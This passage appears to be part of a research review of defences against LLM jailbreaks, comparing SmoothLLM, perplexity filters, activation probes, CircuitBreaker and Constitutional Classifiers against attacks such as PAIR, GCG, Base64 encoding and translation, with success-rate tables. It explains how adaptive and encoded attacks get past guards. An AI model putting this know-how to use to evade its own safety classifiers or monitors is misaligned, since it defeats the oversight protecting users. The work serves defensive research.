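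SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and collects the model's reply to every copy. A judge then labels the replies. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns one that isn't a jailbreak. The idea came from the fragility of GCG's suffixes. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2.

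Chao and colleagues tested both defences against PAIR and GCG, using ten copies and 10% of characters for SmoothLLM.

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, no defence | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| GCG, no defence | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
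| GCG, perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

PAIR's prompts are ordinary English, so a perplexity filter strict enough to block them would also block many harmless prompts. They also still work with typos, because a model can often follow the meaning of a role-play scene when one character in ten is wrong. Typos are more effective against a GCG suffix, which depends on its exact tokens, because changing one character usually produces different tokens.

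SmoothLLM's vote widens this difference. If α is the chance that altering a single copy breaks the attack, the chance that the defence stops it is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

| One altered copy breaks the attack (α) | Ten copies stop the attack |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 90% | over 99.9% |

Voting across ten altered copies of a prompt makes the defence almost certain to work against a fragile attack, but against a robust one it works less well than a single altered copy would.

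The results for GPT-3.5 look odd. A perplexity filter examines only the prompt, yet it removed two thirds of PAIR's jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and just 8% on Vicuna. The same attacker model wrote both sets of prompts, so their perplexity probably didn't differ enough to explain the gap. Some of the GPT-3.5 prompts may have failed when Chao and colleagues sent them a second time, regardless of any defence, in which case the results overstate the effect of both the filter and SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues, all of whom also worked on PAIR, report that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, compared with a factor of five in Chao and colleagues' tests. In both papers, SmoothLLM roughly halved the rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

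All of these prompts came from attacks on undefended models, and Chao and colleagues then replayed the prompts against the defended ones. An attacker who knew about the defence, or who just ran PAIR against the defended model, would keep searching after a failure. SmoothLLM let through 39 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna, or 44%. If an attacker found three different jailbreaks for the same request, and each independently had that chance of working, at least one would get through 83% of the time. Robey and colleagues built an adaptive version of GCG that optimized its suffix against an approximation of SmoothLLM. It worked no better than the ordinary version, but they did not build an adaptive version of PAIR.

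SmoothLLM also needs ten times as many queries when it uses ten copies of a prompt, and altering the text makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On a test of instruction following, Robey and colleagues avoided most of the loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the original trade-off as unfavourable and proposes changing the wording while preserving its meaning.

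Neither defence was designed for competing objectives. Prefix injection and refusal suppression are plain instructions that a model can probably still follow if they contain some typos. A Base64 prompt should be more fragile, because each character of the hidden message depends on two encoded characters. Changing 10% of the encoded text would damage up to about a fifth of the message. SmoothLLM might therefore help against this form of mismatched generalization, although none of the four attacks that Robey and colleagues tested used an encoding.

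### Combining eight defences

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions. They also ran nearly all the attacks against eight defences, separately and together. Five of the defences were classifiers. The other three were a safety reminder added to the prompt, a perplexity filter, and a method that erased parts of the prompt and checked what was left. The table gives success rates, averaged across the models, for some of the attacks and defences.

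| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| AIM | 62% | 62% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Base64 with prefix and style injection | 28% | 28% | 28% | 15% | 6% |

In these tests, the perplexity filter had no effect on PAIR. Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier that detects jailbreak prompts, stopped AIM completely but had little effect on PAIR. AIM uses the same text every time, whereas PAIR writes a new prompt for each request. TAP, a related method, also still succeeded 19% of the time with all eight defences.

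Combining Base64 with prefix and style injection produces an attack close to those that Wei and colleagues built. Prompt Guard missed it entirely, so a detector of familiar jailbreaks evidently doesn't catch every old attack.

Some of the 16% that remained for PAIR may not be meaningful jailbreaks, because the models already answered 42% of the plain questions without an attack or a defence. They answered 86% of the questions about political activities but only 3% of those about illegal activities.

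### Refining the attack against the defended model

Xu and colleagues let attackers revise their prompts in response to a defended model, which is closer to how someone would really use PAIR. They measured each defence by the share of successful attacks it removed:

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

Here α is the success rate without the defence and α_d is the rate with it. The next table uses the study's undefended rates to convert its results for PAIR back into success rates.

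| Defence | What it does | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 79.5% | 37% |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 67.5% | 8% |
| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model to interrupt harmful output | 42.5% | 9% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the reply | 70% | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard | Classifies the prompt | 60% | 37% |
| Hidden State Guard | Classifies the prompt from a model's internal activations | 3% | 1% |

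SelfReminder directly addresses competing objectives by instructing the model to be safe, so following instructions no longer favours only answering the request. It helped Llama-3-8B far more than Mistral-7B, probably because Mistral had weaker safety training for the reminder to reinforce.

Hidden State Guard almost eliminated PAIR's successes. This is surprising because Chua and colleagues found only a weak harm signal in successful PAIR prompts. The guard may be detecting something else, such as the elaborate style of a jailbreak. Xu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts produced clearly different activations in a model's later layers. If the guard relies on style, it might also block harmless role-play. The tests of the defences' side effects used maths and logic problems, so they would not show whether it does.

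The guard did much worse when the attacker translated requests into other languages. It removed 20% of successful attacks on Mistral and 49% on Llama, while CircuitBreaker removed 86% on Mistral and 78% on Llama. A defence can therefore stop nearly all of PAIR's readable English prompts and still miss requests that exploit mismatched generalization.

### Training the model to resist

Of these approaches, only training could remove the conflict between objectives instead of catching its results. The two training changes described earlier, Su and colleagues' safer reference model and Qi and colleagues' refusals that begin partway through a reply, both helped somewhat. CircuitBreaker also changes the model through training, and unlike most filters, it adds almost no delay once the fine-tuning is finished. Xu and colleagues measured an extra 0.2 seconds per request, compared with about 30 seconds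 for Aligner.

Developers can also train a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. In principle, this should help with both failures Wei and colleagues described. Refusal suppression restricts the wording of the reply, but it does not necessarily restrict the reasoning that comes first. If the model decodes a Base64 request while reasoning, it has the request in plain English, the form that safety training covers best.

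Reasoning may help more against disguised requests than against persuasion, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Xu and colleagues list deliberative alignment among the safety measures of OpenAI's o1-mini, which had the lowest average attack success rate of their ten targets, at 16.8% across 13 attacks. Three attacks that disguise the request, CipherChat (ciphers), Flip (reordered text) and Multijail (translation), each succeeded on o1-mini at most 2% of the time. The same three succeeded between 17% and 42.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Xu and colleagues don't list deliberative alignment. But Best-of-N, which alters the request's text at random, rarely worked on either model, and PAIR did about equally well on both.

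Xu and colleagues offer reasoning as only one likely cause of o1-mini's resistance, and the model also had other safeguards. An attack called ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, still succeeded on o1-mini 68.5% of the time, slightly more than its 66% on Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model.

### Making the model reconsider partway through

*Any-Depth Alignment* repeats the header, the short run of tokens that marks where the assistant's turn begins, partway through a reply. Chat models usually learn to refuse immediately after this header, so repeating it can trigger a refusal that the attack had prevented at the start. The method leaves the model's training unchanged.

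The method has two versions. In the first, the system pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and inserts the header into a temporary copy of the conversation, where the model writes up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the real reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues. The second version also inserts the header but generates no text. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, uses the model's activations at the header to classify the reply as harmful or not.

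The researchers first tested this by writing 500 tokens of a harmful answer into the model's turn. On AdvBench, an unmodified Gemma-2-9B then refused to continue 0.4% of the time, while a version trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused 58% of the time. With the repeated header, the unmodified model refused 91% of the time, and the probe stopped every reply.

The probe also worked against attacks on the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average success rate of four automated attacks (GCG, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN) from more than 50% to 2%. On Llama-2, it reduced the success rates of PAIR and TAP to 0%. It wrongly stopped 0.4% of replies on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, and at most 1.8% on seven ordinary benchmarks.

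These results make sense if an attack can disguise a request but still has to elicit a harmful reply. Chua and colleagues found that the model's harm signal returns once a PAIR or DAN jailbreak is under way, and the probe lets the system act on that signal. The method should therefore work against both PAIR and prefix injection, without having to identify which weakness the prompt exploited.

The probe also kept working after later fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning, it still stopped more than 99% of replies that began with 100 harmful tokens. For the model trained with Qi and colleagues' method, the refusal rate on such replies fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps.

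Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is, while a separate guard model can need nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens. But a few harmful tokens may reach the user before the system stops the reply. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch the probe off.

### Separate classifiers for prompts and replies

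A separate classifier avoids competing objectives because its only task is to label text. An instruction to begin a reply with a cheerful promise therefore doesn't set one part of its training against another. Mismatched generalization remains a problem, because the classifier can miss harmful text in a form its own training didn't cover.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried to cover as many forms as possible. The constitution is a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The Anthropic team used a language model without safety training to write thousands of example questions and answers from this list, which they translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreaks. They fine-tuned one model on these examples to check prompts and another to check replies. The reply classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop a reply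 partway through.

The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where someone without expertise would need detailed answers to many questions. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it unusable as a product.

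A later version was far more practical. The team trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and tested them on jailbreaks that used techniques missing from the training data. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the computation required rose by 23.7%.

Safety training made little difference in another of their tests. On a sample of prompts from the people who had attacked the prototype, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time and a safety-trained one 14%. A prompt classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The first two rates were low mainly because the attackers had often changed the question so much that even a model that complied gave little harmful detail.

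Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the system in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with its prompt, since a reply can look harmless on its own. Next, they added a classifier that needs less compute, which screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Finally, they replaced this first screen with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations and combined its score with the larger classifier's.

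For each system, people tried to find one jailbreak that would get it to answer eight test questions. The table lists a jailbreak as high-risk if the system answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
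| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the drop in compute. If the first system added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as in 2025, the last would add less than 1%. The evidence that the last system is more robust is weaker. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, a difference at least this large in the last one's favour would appear about 15% of the time. The last three systems had too few jailbreaks to rank.

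Nobody in the paid programme found a single strategy that got either of the two-stage systems to answer all eight questions. Outside the programme, expert attackers found universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) showed in *STACK* that layered safeguards that stop existing attacks can still fail against attacks designed for them.

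These classifiers probably make PAIR's search much harder, because a prompt has to get past them as well as persuade the model. If PAIR had a 5% chance per query against the model alone, and one in 20 of those successes also got past the classifiers, its chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent queries would fall from 99% to about 20%. But Anthropic's main tests used people and fixed collections of jailbreaks, so PAIR's actual success rate against these systems is uncertain. The classifiers also cover only certain weapons, so they would not stop PAIR from getting help with other harms, such as fraud or harassment, unless someone trained them on those topics too.

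### Does a safeguard have to match the model?

Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. They reasoned from mismatched generalization that each new ability of the model gives attackers another way past a guard that lacks it. For example, if the guard cannot decode Base64, an attacker can write the request in Base64 and ask for the answer in Base64 too.

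Later results give this some support. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues tested three generations of Llama Guard on Base64 requests, which succeeded 16% of the time without a defence. The first version made no difference, the second reduced the rate to 10%, and the third to 3%. Meta also changed the training data between versions, so greater ability may not be the only reason.

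A practical objection to using a guard as large as the model is that it could roughly double the computing needed for each conversation. McKenzie and colleagues expect most developers to use smaller guards to keep their systems fast and cheap. Anthropic, for example, has guarded its Sonnet models with classifiers based on the smaller Haiku.

A guard may also not need to understand everything the model can. Sharma and colleagues trained their prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, including requests for replies that nobody could interpret without the prompt. A guard can block these attempts without being able to decode the messages. But it may also block people with harmless reasons to use an encoding, and developers could hardly block every unfamiliar language in the same way.

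The linear probe is a more interesting challenge to parity. Cunningham and colleagues tested one on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. They estimate that, for Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

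A probe is a very simple guard, but it reads the activations of the model it protects, so it can use whatever information that model has extracted from the prompt. It may therefore achieve parity with little extra compute, rather than show that parity is unnecessary. But reading activations is not enough by itself. Hidden State Guard also uses a model's activations, and it stopped nearly all of PAIR's prompts but missed most of the translated requests that worked on Mistral. Like safety training, a guard of this kind probably needs examples of a type of request before it can reliably detect the harm in it.
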